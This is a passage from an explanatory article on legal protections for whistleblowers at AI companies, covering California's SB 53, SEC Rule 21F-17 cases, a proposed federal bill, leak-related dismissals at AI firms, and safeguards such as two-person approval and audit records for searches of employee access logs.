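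SB 53's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident also applies to these reports. A biologist may know that a model gives alarming answers but not whether 40 or 4,000 people could be hurt. She needs only "reasonable cause" to believe that the danger is large enough, but the Institute for Law & AI expects the threshold to discourage reports. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also criticises the law for limiting which staff and which harms it covers.

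Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel under section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, reproduced by FindLaw. The company has to update the reporter every month on its investigation and show reports and responses to its officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the reporter accuses. It can send the monthly updates without learning who the reporter is by using an outside mailbox that opens with a code number. If the reporter has to open the mailbox through a company login, the access log will contain the reporter's name.

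Covered employees can use the channel if they act in good faith, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. An employee who reports in good faith but without reasonable cause could therefore have her identity exposed and not be protected by this part of the law.

If an employee sues, she first has to show that illegal retaliation contributed to the action taken against her. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for independent reasons. A company therefore has good reason to record why it began a leak investigation before looking at anyone's log. A court can also order temporary relief and must consider the effect on other employees who might speak up.

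The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53, but an employee's own lawsuit could cost the employer much more. The attorney general must start publishing annual summaries of whistleblower reports by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Reading those reports well will take expertise, and Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* reports that the attorney general's office has announced it is hiring an AI expert.

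### Securities law and the federal bill

Rule 21F-17, adopted by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2011, forbids actions that impede people from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation. It expressly covers threats to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to both private and listed companies. It could matter at an AI company if, for instance, executives told investors that a model was secure after an internal test had found that it was not.

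The SEC brought its first case under the rule in 2015, against the engineering company KBR. KBR had required witnesses in internal investigations to sign a statement that threatened discipline if they discussed the interview without the legal department's approval. The company paid $130,000, although the SEC had found no case of the statement stopping anyone from reporting. An AI company that interviews the nine suspects should therefore tell them that they can still speak to regulators.

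A 2022 case is more relevant to access registers. An employee of the technology company NS8 raised concerns about inflated customer data and also contacted the SEC. According to the SEC, co-founder David Hansen helped cut off the employee's access to company systems and later looked at passwords on the employee's computer. Hansen paid $97,523 without admitting or denying the findings. Commissioner Hester Peirce dissented, partly because she thought the order didn't explain how these acts had hindered communication with the SEC. Her objection suggests that a court might read the rule against hindering such communication more narrowly, but companies should still be careful about closing an employee's account soon after the employee reports a problem.

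In July 2024 a group of OpenAI employees complained to the SEC that the company's agreements could require staff to give up whistleblower awards and get permission before speaking to regulators. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. It had already dropped contract terms that stopped former staff from criticising it. The complaint doesn't appear to have led to a public enforcement action.

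Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with a matching bill in the House. It would protect employees and contractors who report security failures that could let someone steal advanced AI, or substantial and specific dangers to public safety or national security. Anyone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and later go to federal court. The bill doesn't appear to have become law, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

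### Dismissals for leaking

Google placed the engineer Blake Lemoine on leave in June 2022 and dismissed him the following month. He had published his conversations with LaMDA, an unreleased language model that he believed was sentient. Google said he had persistently broken its employment and data security policies, and called his claims about the model unfounded. Lemoine said he was sharing a discussion he had had with a colleague, meaning the model. He had also given documents to a US senator's office as evidence of alleged religious discrimination. An access log might have shown only that he had used the model, and not that he had published the conversations or given documents to the senator's office.

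In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that June, Aschenbrenner said he had sent three outside researchers a planning document about safety for comment, after removing what he considered sensitive. He said OpenAI found the alleged leak by going through all his digital records from his time there. He also said that an earlier memo warning the board about weak security was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised had led to his departure, and it disputed his description of its security. Izmailov doesn't appear to have published his side.

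If the same dispute arose under SB 53, the two documents would have to be considered separately. A covered employee's memo to someone with authority over him could be protected if it described a sufficiently serious danger, but sending a document to outside researchers would not be. It would be hard to determine whether the memo contributed to the dismissal. If it did, the company would have to prove that it would have dismissed him for the other document alone.

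In early 2025, Meta dismissed about 20 employees for sharing confidential information. The company said it had told staff when they joined, and reminded them later, that leaking broke its rules whatever the motive. Such a policy is simple to enforce, but the law sometimes requires the company to ask about motive. The dismissed employees' names and accounts are mostly unknown, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them had a legally protected reason for sharing the information.

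### Safeguards on searching the logs

The company can reduce the risk to a whistleblower and still look for a thief. It could require a written reason and independent approval before searching for the newspaper's source, the same safeguards that would suit a search in Munich. A lawyer outside the security team could give the approval and have the power to narrow the search. For example, the lawyer might allow a list of accounts that copied the file to an outside device, but refuse access to all the messages the nine people had sent.

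This approval must not delay the response to an active theft. The company could suspend an account immediately, preserve the records and wait for approval before anyone reads them. If investigators have to read the records sooner to stop someone copying a model, the second person could review that decision within 24 hours.

Each search also needs its own record, listing the investigator, the approver, the reason, the search terms and the accounts searched. Otherwise an administrator could look for a whistleblower and leave no trace. The company can protect this record with the same hash chain as the access log and have someone outside the technical team review it. The reviewer might notice, for example, that the security team ran 12 searches in the week after an employee complained to the attorney general, although nothing had been stolen.

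People outside the security team should run the reporting channel, on a system the security team can't search. The lawyer who approves a search shouldn't ask the channel's staff whether a suspect has made a report, because even a refusal to answer could reveal that the suspect has. It is safer for an outside law firm to examine the search results and pass on only the evidence of theft.

A second approver is little use if both approvers answer to the person who wants the whistleblower's name. In 2016 Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, had the bank's security team try to identify the author of an anonymous letter about a senior recruit. The team got help from an American law enforcement agency but didn't find the author. British regulators fined Staley £642,430 in 2018, and New York's financial regulator fined the bank $15 million. An AI company could avoid a similar case by giving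 an independent director the final decision whenever a report concerns its executives.

Governments have adopted parts of this design. The 2011 executive order that created the American government's insider threat programme bars the programme from trying to detect disclosures that whistleblower law protects. In Britain, police who want communications data to identify a journalist's source need approval from a judicial commissioner. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required that reports be kept from any director accused in them.

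In its October 2024 safety policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy, and OpenAI has published a policy on raising concerns. But no frontier AI company appears to have published a rule that requires a second person to approve searches of its employees' logs, or one that requires a record of each search. RAND and Thiergart et al. recommend two-person approval to protect model weights and other critical operations, but their recommendations don't specifically cover searches for the source of a leak.
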